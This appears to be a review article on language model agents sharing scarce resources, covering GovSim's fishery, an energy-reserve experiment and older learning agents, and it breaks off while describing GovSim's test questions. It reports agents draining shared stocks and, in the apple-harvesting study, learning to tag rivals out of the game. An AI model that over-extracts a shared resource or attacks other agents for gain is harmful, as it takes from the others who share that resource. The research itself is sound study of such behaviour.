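# Resource scarcity and exploitative behaviour among language model agents

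## Shared resources, scarcity and what counts as exploitation

A language model agent is a program that describes a situation in words to a large language model, reads an action from the reply and carries it out. When several agents share a limited supply of something, such as computing time, stored energy or fish in a simulated lake, each can gain by taking more than its share, but the supply may run out if they all do so. In recent years researchers have built small simulations to find out how often this happens, whether greater scarcity makes it worse, and which rules prevent it.

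Economists and political scientists call a resource common-pool when many users can draw on it, it is difficult to keep any of them out, and each unit one user takes leaves less for the rest. Fisheries, groundwater basins and grazing land are the usual examples. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described what he called the tragedy of the commons. In his example, a pasture is open to all, and each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so the herders keep adding animals until the grass is gone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom responded with field studies of fishers, irrigators and herders who had sustained such resources for a long time by making and enforcing their own rules. Her laboratory work also found, however, that anonymous people who cannot talk to one another overharvest.

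### From agent-based models to language model agents

Researchers in this field used simulation before they used language models. In an agent-based model, a researcher writes a decision rule for each of many agents, runs them in a shared environment and observes what the group does. *On agent-based modeling and computational social science* (2014) contrasts this method with equation-based modelling. An equation-based model of a fishery might use one equation to calculate the total catch from the size of the stock, while an agent-based model might simulate a hundred boats, each with its own rule for when to sail and when to stop. The agents can differ in how self-interested or sociable they are and in whether they learn from experience.

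In a classic model of this kind, the researcher knows exactly why a boat sailed, because they wrote the rule for it. A language model agent's way of deciding comes from training, so the researcher has to infer it from what the agent does.

Much of the work on shared resources borrows a fishery from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Each month the program sends the model a prompt that casts it as John, a fisherman who shares a lake with Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, and explains how the fish reproduce. A ton of fish earns $1,000, and all five are told to earn as much as possible over the long run. The prompt also includes John's memories and the current stock, and ends with a request for a catch between 0 and 100 tons. The program collects the five requests privately and removes the requested fish all at once. If the requests add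 up to more than the lake holds, the program distributes the available tons at random until none remain.

The agents then talk in a group chat. A moderator announces who caught what, and the program asks one agent after another what it would say next. Each agent also writes down what it should remember for planning. The model keeps nothing between requests, so an agent's memory consists of sentences that the program pastes into later prompts.

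Other experiments remove much of this. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, replace the fishers with four electricity users who share an energy reserve. Each model returns four numbers (energy to store, to contribute, to request and to do without) and a short justification. The agents cannot exchange messages or see what the others took, and they do not know how many rounds remain. *Theory of Scene* (2026) keeps GovSim's pool and arithmetic but removes the conversation. Agents that cannot communicate cannot make promises or threats, so any restraint has to come from their own reasoning about the stock and, where they can see them, past catches.

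Usually every agent in the group is a copy of the same model, an arrangement known as self-play. The agents are also usually equals. In GovSim, as Borah (2026) points out in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, all agents have the same role and the same right to extract. This is a considerable simplification, because most real commons have owners, officials or upstream users.

### A lake that doubles

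The GovSim lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. After each month's fishing, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Five agents can therefore each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100.

The table shows the lake's fish stock over time when every agent catches the same amount each month. The last column gives each agent's total catch after twelve months, the length of a full run.

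| Catch per agent | Stock, month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total per agent after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 tons |
| 11 tons | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 39 tons |
| 12 tons | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 32 tons |
| 15 tons | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 tons |

If five agents each take 12 tons a month from a lake holding 100 tons of fish, they take 60 tons in the first month and leave 40, which double to 80. In the second month they take another 60 and leave 20, which double to 40. In the third month they try to take 60, but only 40 remain, so they empty the lake. At 15 tons each, they empty it in the second month. At 11 tons each, one ton more than the lake can sustain, they empty it in the fourth.

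The decline is fast because the effects of overfishing compound. If the lake is d tons short of full and the group takes 50 + x tons, the lake will be 2(d + x) tons short the next month. Starting from a full lake, an excess of 10 tons each month leaves it 20 tons short, then 60, then empty. Early on, the damage is easy to repair. With 80 tons in the lake, one month at 6 tons each brings it back to 100, but with 40 tons, even a month without fishing brings it back only to 80.

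Over a year, then, even a purely selfish agent does far better in a group where everyone catches 10 tons a month than in one where everyone catches 12. But no single agent sets the group's catch. If one agent catches 11 tons from a full lake while the other four catch 10 each, it gains a ton now, but the lake stands at only 98 tons next month. The group must then catch 48 tons instead of 50 for the lake to refill. If the five split that loss equally, each loses 0.4 tons, though only one of them gained the extra ton.

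With n agents, each one loses 2/n tons next month for every extra ton caught now. A lone fisher loses 2 tons, so overfishing is a mistake unless next month counts for less than half as much as this one. With five agents, each loses only 0.4 tons, so an agent gains by overfishing if the others do not react. But agents who meet every month can respond by taking more themselves, and game theorists have known for decades that the prospect of this response can make restraint worthwhile even for selfish agents, provided they value the future enough. A known final month weakens this incentive, because nobody has a reason to leave fish in the lake at the end of it. The GovSim instructions accordingly give the length only as "many months".

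### Logistic growth and the maximum sustainable yield

Fish do not really double on schedule until they hit a ceiling. Since the 1950s fisheries economists have mostly used a smoother rule, logistic growth, in which a stock of size S grows in each round by

rS(1 − S/K).

K is the capacity, the largest stock the environment can hold, and r is the regeneration rate, which governs how fast the stock recovers. Growth approaches zero when the stock S is small, because there are few fish to breed, and when S is close to K, because there is little room for more. Growth peaks at S = K/2, where the slope of the curve, r(1 − 2S/K), is zero. Substituting K/2 for S in the formula gives a maximum growth of rK/4.

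That amount is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest per round that the resource can replace indefinitely. If a group takes more than rK/4 every round, it exceeds what the stock can regrow at any size, so the stock must fall. The doubling lake has a cruder growth curve of much the same shape, which also peaks at half of capacity. When 50 tons or fewer are left, growth equals the amount left, and above 50 tons it equals the unused capacity. A logistic lake with a capacity of 100 tons would need an r of 2 to have the same maximum yield of 50 tons per round.

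Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the logistic rule for their energy reserve, which holds 60 kilowatt-hours at full health. With r at 0.611, the reserve regains at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, when it is half full, and about 6.9 when it is a quarter or three quarters full. The four agents together need 11 kilowatt-hours a round. If they drew that amount from a half-full reserve, ignoring the wear that the experiment also models, the reserve would lose under 2 kilowatt-hours in each of the first few rounds, then lose more each round as regrowth slowed, and would be empty in the tenth. A logistic stock can therefore look healthy for some time while the group overdraws it, which can hardly happen with the doubling lake.

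### What scarcity can mean

Experimenters make a resource scarce in several ways, and the ways are not interchangeable.

The simplest form of scarcity is a smaller stock. Suppose a bad season leaves 60 tons in the doubling lake. If the five agents take 2 tons each, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month, so the agents have only one lean month. Under logistic growth, a low stock can be more dangerous. With r raised to 0.917, the energy reserve regains up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round, more than the 11 that the agents need. But regrowth reaches 11 only while the reserve holds between roughly 17 and 43 kilowatt-hours. If the reserve ever fell below 17, the same demand would drain it.

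Slower regrowth is a lasting change. If the remaining fish increased by half each month instead of doubling, the lake could replace only 33 tons a month, and agents who kept catching 10 tons each would empty it. Lowering the lake's capacity, K, has a similar effect because it also reduces the amount the lake can replace.

The demand-to-yield ratio is the total amount the agents need per round divided by the maximum sustainable yield. The resource is scarce when the ratio is above 1, which can result from slow regrowth, more users or greater need per user. For example, seven agents who each want 10 tons from the doubling lake have a ratio of 1.4. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues separate the effects of slow regrowth and high demand. In their main experiment, they hold demand at 11 kilowatt-hours and lower only the regeneration rate, which raises the ratio from 0.8 through 1.0 and 1.1 to 1.2.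 In a further condition, they restore fast regrowth and raise demand to 16.2 kilowatt-hours, which also gives a ratio of 1.2. If agents behave the same way in both conditions with a ratio of 1.2, slow regrowth alone cannot be the cause.

Scarcity is harsher when supply falls below subsistence need, the amount an agent must obtain each round to stay in the simulation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) sets this need at 7 fish for each of five agents, or 35 in total. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and when these run out it leaves the simulation permanently.

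Rehm distinguishes feasible from infeasible scarcity with three versions of the lake. In the plentiful version, the lake can yield 50 fish a round, and the five agents need 35. In the middle version, its capacity shrinks during the run until it yields 32.5. All five agents can still survive, because the larger early yields exactly make up for the later shortfall, but only if they save fish and waste none. In the version Rehm calls fatal, the yield falls to 28, which is enough for only four agents.

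Scarcity is feasible when supply is tight but some available course of action sustains both the resource and every agent. It is infeasible when no pattern of harvesting can do so, and then someone must lose out or the group must draw on reserves. In one variant of the fatal lake, Rehm gives the group a treasury of 100 units. The lake falls at most 7 fish short per round, so the treasury would cover the shortfall for all twelve rounds if the agents agreed to hand it out.

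A demand-to-yield ratio above 1 does not by itself make a resource impossible to sustain. At a ratio of 1.2, the four electricity users are short by a total of 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round. Each has a night-time demand of 10 kilowatt-hours, of which 3 are flexible, so the reserve would hold if each went without about half a kilowatt-hour. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues confirm this with a computed benchmark, which searches for the one policy that serves the group best when all four follow it. Under the same rules the models faced, the policy it finds always keeps the reserve at or above its most productive level, so any depletion the models cause in that setting is avoidable. On Rehm's fatal lake without a treasury, by contrast, an agent may starve even if no agent is to blame.

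### Over-extraction, defection and direct harm

An exploitative strategy is a pattern of action that benefits an agent at others' expense. Experimenters look for it in three places, and may find it in one but not the others.

Over-extraction means that a group takes more in total than the resource can replace, so that later supply falls, whoever is responsible. An agent defects when it does what is better for itself at the group's expense, even though everyone would be better off if all showed restraint. If one fisher takes 18 tons and the other four cut back to 8 each to protect the lake, the total is 50 and the lake stays full, so the first fisher has defected but the group has not over-extracted. Five agents who each believe in good faith that 12 tons is a safe catch will over-extract, even though none of them is trying to profit at the others' expense.

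Direct harm covers theft, attack and sabotage, where an agent acts on another agent and not only on the resource. Its relation to over-extraction can be perverse, as an experiment that predates language model agents shows. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) placed learning agents on a map with apples that grow back faster the more apples remain nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. The agents started with random actions and learned by trial and error which ones brought them apples. They could also "tag" one another with a beam, which removed the tagged agent from the game for 25 steps but did not directly change either agent's points.

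A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, much as one would expect from the arithmetic for a lone fisher. Groups went through three phases. For about 900 rounds, apples stayed plentiful because the agents were not yet good at finding them. Then the agents became efficient and stripped the map, until at the low point they were collecting less than half of what they had gathered by moving at random. After about 1,500 rounds, the harvest recovered because the agents had learned to tag rivals with a beam, which took them out of the game. They first did this when apples were very scarce, so that they could take the apples a rival would have taken, and later did it in times of greater plenty too. With more agents out of the game at any moment, fewer were picking and the apples could regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable habits.

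The results would have looked like a success if judged only by the number of apples collected, so Perolat and colleagues measured four things: total harvest, equality of shares, sustainability (how late in the game the harvest comes) and peace (the time agents spend untagged). In another experiment, they gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, which took over a territory, kept the others out and collected more than they did. These were simple learners trained from scratch and rewarded for apples, so their behaviour does not predict how a language model will act. But the experiments show that scarcity can lead to direct harm even when nobody designs the agents to want it, and that a thriving resource is poor evidence of good behaviour.

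An empty lake is equally poor evidence of bad behaviour. Agents could run down the stock in the earlier example from 100 to 80, 40 and then 0 because they misjudge how fish reproduce, because they know the limit but expect the others to ignore it and see no point in holding back alone, or because they want as much as possible before the fish are gone. Only the last reason looks exploitative in the ordinary sense. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a partial grasp of how the reserve renews itself and a failure to coordinate could each explain the depleted reserves in their experiment, and that the experiment cannot separate these causes.

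To tell exploitation from confusion, an experimenter has to change more than the supply. In a fishing simulation, the experimenter can put an agent alone on the lake, where overfishing can hurt only itself, or state the safe catch in the prompt so the agent doesn't have to calculate it. If the agents can talk, the experimenter can compare what each promised with what it then took. A plentiful lake with the same instructions also helps, because agents that empty it too are not reacting to scarcity. None of these checks measures intention directly, but confusion is an unlikely explanation when an agent knows the limit, has agreed to it and still exceeds it.

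### Four views of what scarcity does

Researchers have drawn four different conclusions from experiments of this kind. One is that scarcity changes behaviour, so that models which leave a resource intact when supply is ample take too much of it once demand exceeds the yield. Another is that supply matters little, because agents that cannot work out the long-run effect of their catches will deplete a well-stocked lake as well as a poorly stocked one. Some evidence also suggests that a visible shortage makes agents cautious, so that they take less when they see the stock running low. Finally, many researchers in the tradition of Ostrom hold that the amount of fish matters less than institutions, meaning standing rules and any monitoring, voting or penalties that go with them.

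Some of these views are compatible, since a group might plan badly and still respond to a good rule. They differ on whether agents whose survival is at stake go beyond overfishing to theft, attack and cheating. They also differ on whether a rush on a limited service is exploitation or mere crowding, where agents ask for the same capacity at the same time because they cannot coordinate. Another dispute is how far the results depend on a particular model, the wording of its instructions or agents copying one another, and so would disappear if these changed. The hardest question for those who trust rules is whether agents will still adopt and obey them in a case like Rehm's fatal lake, where there is not enough for everyone.

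## The view that scarcity makes agents over-extract

The argument that scarcity itself drives over-extraction is based on incentives. An agent that leaves fish in a lake gives up part of today's catch for later ones. The more slowly the fish grow back, the smaller those later catches are, and the less reason the agent has to leave fish in the lake. If agents respond to incentives even roughly, a group that conserves a fast-growing resource should deplete a slow-growing one. In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reported such a pattern in language models from three companies.

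### When restraint pays

We can calculate the incentive using a general version of the doubling lake. N agents share the lake, and the fish left after each month's fishing multiply by a regrowth factor g, up to the lake's capacity K. In the original example, N is 5, g is 2 and K is 100 tons.

For the lake to be full again next month, the group must leave K/g tons in it. It can therefore take K − K/g, and an equal share of that is

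s = K(g − 1)/(gN).

Suppose one agent empties the lake while the others take their usual shares. It gets its own share s plus the K/g tons that would have stayed behind to breed. After that, nobody catches anything again.

Whether the grab is worthwhile depends on how much the agent cares about later months. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A ton next month is worth δ tons now, a ton the month after is worth δ² tons, and so on. A share of s tons every month for ever is then worth s + δs + δ²s + …, which adds up to s/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if

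s/(1 − δ) ≥ s + K/g.

Subtracting s from both sides leaves sδ/(1 − δ) ≥ K/g. Once the formula for s goes in, K/g cancels, and the condition becomes δ(g − 1) ≥ N(1 − δ), or

δ ≥ N/(N + g − 1).

The table applies this to five agents on a lake of 100 tons.

| Regrowth factor g | Sustainable catch per agent each month | Catch from one grab | Lowest discount factor at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
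| 2 | 10 tons | 60 tons | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 tons | 73.3 tons | 0.91 |
| 1.25 | 4 tons | 84 tons | 0.95 |

Slower regrowth weakens the incentive for restraint in two ways. Each agent's steady catch shrinks, and a grab yields more because the other agents have to leave more fish in the lake. A grab equals six months of steady catches when the fish double each month, and 21 months when they increase by only a quarter.

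The discount factor can also represent the chance that fishing continues for another month. In that case, an agent that values every month equally should still empty the doubling lake if the simulation has more than a one in six chance of ending each month. If the regrowth factor is 1.25, that threshold falls to one in 21.

Adding users has the same effect as slowing regrowth, because only the ratio of N to g − 1 matters. Ten agents on the doubling lake need a discount factor of 0.91, as do five agents when the fish stock grows by half. For a lone agent on the doubling lake, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5, which matches the earlier calculation.

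The size of the lake does not affect the choice between the steady catch and the grab, because halving the lake halves both. A single bad season does not necessarily raise the temptation either. Suppose the doubling lake in the earlier example is down to 60 tons. An agent that empties it gets 52 tons, which is still 50 more than its share of 2, and it still loses 10 tons in every later month, so the threshold stays at 0.83.

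This changes once an agent needs a minimum catch to survive. A lake that holds 60 tons and doubles its stock each month can sustain a catch of 6 tons per month for each of five agents. If each needs 7, the figure Rehm uses, an agent without savings that takes only its fair share drops out and gets no benefit from next month's fish. If the other four take their 6 tons and it empties the lake, it gets 36 tons, enough for five months if the fish can be stored. A small lake can therefore cause over-extraction even though its size doesn't affect the formula.

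The calculation assumes that the sixtieth ton is worth as much as the first, that an agent can catch any amount in a month at no cost, and that shares are equal. If each agent could catch at most 20 tons a month, a single overfisher could not empty the doubling lake in that time, and the others would have time to react. If shares were unequal, an agent that got only 5 tons a month from the doubling lake would need a discount factor of 0.91 to leave the rest alone.

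Passing the threshold does not guarantee restraint either. Above it, restraint is worthwhile only for an agent that expects the others to hold back too, because if they empty the lake this month, they will also take the fish it left. Below the threshold, an agent gains by emptying the lake even if it trusts the others completely, and they cannot deter it by threatening to overfish later, because there will be nothing left to catch.

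### The regrowth threshold in experiments with people

Economists have tested a threshold of this sort in the laboratory. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability*, studied a game in which the stock in each round depends on how much the players took in the previous round. In their model, if the resource regrows fast enough, the players face no dilemma and the resource lasts indefinitely in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing course alone. If regrowth is slower, the players deplete the resource.

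The results from the laboratory groups partly confirmed this prediction. Groups needed fast regrowth to preserve the resource, but fast regrowth was not enough. Before the game, the researchers had measured how willing each person was to follow a rule at some cost to themselves, and under favourable conditions only groups with enough rule-followers preserved the resource. In a working paper of the same title, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2013) had also found that grouping people with others of their own type made the resource easier to manage.

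Slow regrowth was enough to make these groups deplete the resource, as the scarcity view predicts, but many people also depleted a resource that, according to the model, they had every reason to keep. For people, at least, the formula seems to show when preservation becomes possible, while other factors determine whether it happens.

People may also respond to the size of the stock, which the formula leaves out. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of people drew on a renewable resource in continuous time, and their use of aggressive strategies depended on its starting level. The researchers suggest that people would therefore use such a resource better if it started with a healthy stock. The game had several equilibria, so a low starting stock may have pushed some pairs towards a worse one.

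### A shared reserve with slower and slower regrowth

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used their energy reserve to test language models in a similar way. Each group consisted of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, and played for 24 rounds. They ran each model ten times in each of six conditions, for a total of 180 runs.

During the day in each round, each agent has 7.25 kilowatt-hours of surplus electricity, which it can store in its own battery or give to the reserve. At night it needs 10 kilowatt-hours. It can switch off up to 3 kilowatt-hours of flexible load, draw on its battery, and request the rest from the reserve. An agent that stores its whole surplus and switches nothing off is normally 2.75 kilowatt-hours short, which makes 11 for the group. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, the program cuts them all in the same proportion, and the agents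 buy the missing electricity from the grid, which the prompt describes as expensive. Heavy use and deep discharge also reduce how much the reserve can hold in later rounds.

The reserve starts half full, at 30 kilowatt-hours. The researchers lowered the regeneration rate from one condition to the next and measured what they call the reserve gap. This is the reserve's nightly shortfall below half its current capacity, as a fraction of that half, averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half, and a gap of 1 would mean it was empty every night.

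| Average reserve gap | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.2, fast regrowth | Ratio 1.2, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 | 0.463 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 | 0.581 |

The ratios are demand-to-yield ratios. When the reserve could replace what the agents needed, all three models left it in good condition. When need exceeded the maximum yield, all three ran it down, more so at a ratio of 1.2 than at 1.1. For each model, all ten runs at 1.1 had a larger gap than any of the ten at 1.0. If the regeneration rate made no difference, this result would occur about once in 185,000 tries for any one model.

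At a ratio of 1.1, the average reserve first fell below half capacity between rounds 8 and 12, depending on the model, and at 1.2 between rounds 5 and 7. In 29 of the 30 ordinary runs at 1.2, the reserve eventually became effectively empty, on average in round 14 for Grok, round 17 for Gemini and round 20 for GPT. An empty reserve does not regrow, and no group rebuilt its reserve.

At a ratio of 1.2, each model's groups therefore bought at least 93% of their grid electricity in the second half of the run, after round 12. Between ratios of 1.0 and 1.2, average purchases per run rose from 1.3 to 16.8 kilowatt-hours for GPT's groups, from 6.5 to 39.7 for Gemini's and from 0.5 to 28.4 for Grok's. The reserve also lost between 4.9 and 7.2 kilowatt-hours of capacity at a ratio of 1.2, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 at a ratio of 1.0.

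Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this over-extraction self-defeating, and the figures support them. At a ratio of 1.2, the group could have saved the reserve by giving up 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round, or roughly 45 over the whole run. With the reserve empty, the group was short by 11 kilowatt-hours every round. Grok's groups spent about ten rounds in that state, for a total shortfall of about 110.

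The fast-regrowth condition shows that depletion depended on need relative to yield, not on slow regrowth itself. The reserve regrew almost as fast as in the plentiful condition, but need was also higher, which kept the ratio of need to yield at 1.2, and all three models depleted the reserve even further. The gaps were larger because the same ratio now meant a shortfall of 2.7 kilowatt-hours a round instead of 1.83, from a reserve of the same size.

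In the doubling lake, by contrast, an agent's needs don't affect the temptation until survival is at stake. The difference comes from the payoffs. A fisher profits from every extra ton, so the temptation is to take a large amount at once. An electricity user gains nothing from electricity beyond its need, and the program cuts any larger request to the agent's unmet need, so the temptation is to keep meeting its full need for as long as the reserve lasts.

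The last column of the table shows the same condition run at a higher reasoning effort, which lets a model work through more steps before it answers. Gemini improved, with its gap falling from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT and Grok did slightly worse, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Even Gemini's average reserve fell below half capacity at some point.

### Would selfish but patient users have done better?

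The researchers computed a planner's outcome and an open-access outcome for comparison. They counted each kilowatt-hour bought from the grid as a loss of 1 and each one switched off as a loss of a half, and discounted later losses. The planner's outcome is the group-wide benchmark mentioned earlier. In the open-access outcome, each user minimises its own losses, taking the others' policies as given.

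At a discount factor of 0.95, both calculations give a reserve gap of zero at every ratio in the main experiment. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the empty reserves, because users who cared only about their own supply would still have kept the reserve going if they gave enough weight to later rounds.

Less patient users would have depleted the resource, but only when supply was tight. At a ratio of 1.1, the open-access gap is 0.042 with a discount factor of 0.92 and 0.356 with one of 0.90. At a ratio of 1.2, the corresponding gaps are 0.326 and 0.582. When the ratio is 1.0 or less, the gap is zero at every discount factor tested. As with the lake, restraint requires a minimum level of patience, which rises as supply tightens.

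The models' results in the main experiment fall within this range. GPT's gaps lie between those of selfish users with discount factors of 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's lie between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's are close to those for 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave like impatient optimisers. This conclusion describes the path of the reserve, and they say they have not estimated a discount factor inside the models.

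The comparison is also approximate. Each computed user follows a constant policy, while a model can change its policy every round. The search for the open-access outcome stops once it finds no change of policy that would improve a user's result by more than about 5%, so it may miss better policies.

### Did the agents change, or only the supply?

A simple fixed rule describes Grok-4.3's behaviour better than impatience does. Under this rule, each agent stores its whole surplus, switches nothing off, gives nothing to the reserve and requests whatever it still needs, no matter how full the reserve is. Anyone can calculate the rule's effect on the reserve from the researchers' published equations. The table compares the resulting reserve gaps with Grok's and with those of selfish users at a discount factor of 0.90.

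| Reserve gap | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.2, fast regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Selfish users, discount factor 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |

In the main experiment, the fixed habit and impatient self-interest lead to nearly the same result, so the data don't favour either explanation. With fast regrowth, selfish users with a discount factor of 0.90 would have left most of the reserve's productive stock in place, while the fixed habit drains it as far as Grok did. Even less patient selfish users might also drain it, but that would explain Grok's behaviour only if Grok became less patient when regrowth sped up.

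The fixed habit also matches the timing. Each agent's battery starts with 2.5 kilowatt-hours, so under the fixed habit the group requests only 1 kilowatt-hour on the first night and 11 on every later night. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve first climbs to 38 kilowatt-hours, then falls below half capacity in round 5 and is empty in round 14. Grok's groups emptied theirs in round 14.3 on average.

So Grok's agents apparently did not become greedier as supply tightened, but kept requesting the same amount, which the reserve could no longer replace. GPT and Gemini had smaller gaps than the fixed habit in every scarce condition, which suggests they held back somewhat or gave some of their surplus to the reserve, but not enough to save it.

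Gemini's total requests can overstate how much it drained the reserve. Over the first twelve rounds at a ratio of 1.2, its groups requested 1.48 times the reserve's peak regrowth, compared with 1.11 for Grok and 1.04 for GPT, but Gemini's reserves lasted longer than Grok's. When an agent gives energy by day and takes it back at night, total requests rise but the reserve drains very little. The same happens when an agent requests more than it needs, because the program reduces the request.

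Grok's agents eventually adjusted, but too late to save the reserve. During the ten or so rounds with an empty reserve, a group was short by about 110 kilowatt-hours but bought only about 28 from the grid, so the agents must have covered most of the difference by switching off flexible load.

Scarcity in this experiment thus turned a harmless habit into over-extraction. The experiment could hardly have shown whether scarcity can also make agents seek more than before, because an agent that tried to hoard would have received no more than its unmet need.

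### What the agents could know

Each agent's goal, set in the prompt, was to maintain its own "operational continuity" throughout the run, which in practice meant meeting its essential needs, limiting expensive imports and switched-off load, and keeping some charge in its battery. The prompt included a warning that heavy use of the reserve would lower future capacity "for everyone, including you", but no instruction to preserve the reserve or to cooperate.

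The agents had little information, because the prompt showed them only the current state of the reserve. An agent in round 8 could see that the reserve held 24 kilowatt-hours but not that it had held 30 a few rounds earlier. The prompt also did not show how much the other three agents needed.

The agents could still have stopped the reserve from shrinking by each requesting no more than a quarter of its expected regrowth for the day, which every prompt included. In the first round at a ratio of 1.2, the expected regrowth was 9.17 kilowatt-hours, so each agent could have requested up to 2.29, which is 0.46 less than it usually needs. But an agent that follows this rule alone goes short by the full amount and only slows the decline. Without messages or a record of withdrawals, it cannot tell whether any other agent is following the rule.

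The experiment as a whole cannot separate short-sightedness, misunderstanding and failed coordination, but Gemini's improvement at high effort suggests that poor reasoning caused much of its depletion, since its incentives and information had not changed. There is no similar evidence for GPT and Grok. Researchers could test a single agent with a reserve a quarter of the size. If it still ran the reserve dry, failed coordination could not be the reason, because it would have nobody to coordinate with. They could also let the four agents exchange messages, or could state the safe request in the prompt.

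The experiment used one prompt and three models, two of them (GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite) lightweight and built for speed and low cost. Within those limits, it firmly establishes that the outcome depends on whether need exceeds yield.

Its plentiful condition, however, is an easy test of restraint. When regrowth covers everyone's needs, agents that ask only for what they need leave the reserve intact without giving anything up. In GovSim, by contrast, fishers earn money from every ton they catch, so they have a reason to overfish however well stocked the lake is. Most groups of models that Piatti and colleagues tested failed to sustain the lake, even though the remaining fish could double between harvests.

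## The view that agents fail to plan, scarce or not

The five fishers on the GovSim lake face no shortage, since each can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. Yet most of the groups that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the lake, usually in the first month or two. The researchers concluded that most of the models could not work out the long-term effects of their catches.

Poor foresight could also explain the drained energy reserves. Agents that never consider later supply would keep requesting what they need, as Grok's apparently did, whether or not the reserve can replace what they take. On this view, the agents plan just as poorly when energy is plentiful, but the failure is only noticeable when it is scarce.

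If this view is right, groups should fail even where restraint would give everyone an ample catch, and do much better once someone works out the consequences for them. GovSim provides evidence on both points.

### Three settings with the same arithmetic

GovSim has two settings besides the lake. In one, five shepherds share a pasture with up to 100 hectares of grass. Each flock they send there eats one hectare a month and saves its owner a thousand dollars in feed. In the other, five factory owners share a river, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of the water. The grass and the clean water recover and collapse by the same rules as the fish.

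The agents harvest, talk and reflect. In reflection, the program lists an agent's memories and asks the model what general insights follow from them. The harvest comes before the discussion, so the agents decide on their first catch before they have talked to each other.

Piatti and colleagues define a sustainability threshold, the largest total harvest that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. If the lake holds a stock of h and the group takes x, the remaining h − x doubles, so the stock holds steady or grows when 2(h − x) ≥ h. The threshold is therefore h/2.

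They use several measures to compare runs. Survival time is the number of months the resource lasts, up to 12, and the survival rate is the percentage of runs that reach 12. Gain is the average agent's total harvest, which comes to 120 units if everyone takes 10 a month for a year. Equality is 100% when all five agents end up with the same total and falls as their totals diverge. Over-usage is the percentage of individual harvests that exceed the sustainable level.

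### A full lake, emptied in a month

Piatti and colleagues tested sixteen models from 2023 and 2024 (they write fifteen but report results for sixteen). Five copies of each model played each setting five times, and the resource lasted all twelve months in 25 of the 240 runs.

| Model | Lake: full-year runs out of 5 | Pasture | River | Average survival time | Average gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
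| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 9.3 months | 66 units |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6.9 months | 59 units |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6.6 months | 62 units |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 months | 36 units |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 months | 32 units |
| Eleven other models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 months | 20 to 24 units |

Eight of the eleven models in the last row emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Each of their agents got 20 tons and then nothing, when it could have had 120 tons over the year, a very poor result even by a selfish standard. The agents did not overfish out of need, since they could stay in the simulation without any fish.

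GPT-4-turbo's groups preserved the lake in all five runs but lost the pasture in the second month of all five. The payoffs were the same in both settings, so simple greed would not explain the difference. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier to manage because it involves only one quantity, fish, while the other settings involve two, such as sheep and grass. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude-3 Opus did better with the pasture than with the lake.

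Some successful groups took too little. GPT-4o's fishers kept the fish stock from collapsing in every run, but each caught only 71 tons over the year, about 6 a month, when they could safely have caught 10. GPT-4-turbo's agents also tended to argue in their discussions for limits below the safe level. An agent that knew the safe limit and wanted as much as possible would have no reason to leave so much in the lake, but an agent might do so if it was unsure of the limit or expected others to exceed it.

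The full-lake collapses show that agents can over-extract without scarcity. They do not show how much scarcity adds, because every run used the same capacity, regrowth and number of agents. Piatti and colleagues left changes in regrowth and sudden losses of stock to later work. Scarcity could also have had little further effect in their experiments, since groups that empty a full lake in a month can hardly do worse with a poorer one.

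### Can the models work out the safe catch?

The researchers also gave the models four kinds of test question outside the simulation. In the first, a model had to predict next month's stock if every agent took a given amount. In the second, it had to choose its own harvest without talking to anyone. In the other two, it had to work out the largest harvest per agent that would keep the stock from shrinking, once with a statement that everyone takes the same amount and once without it.

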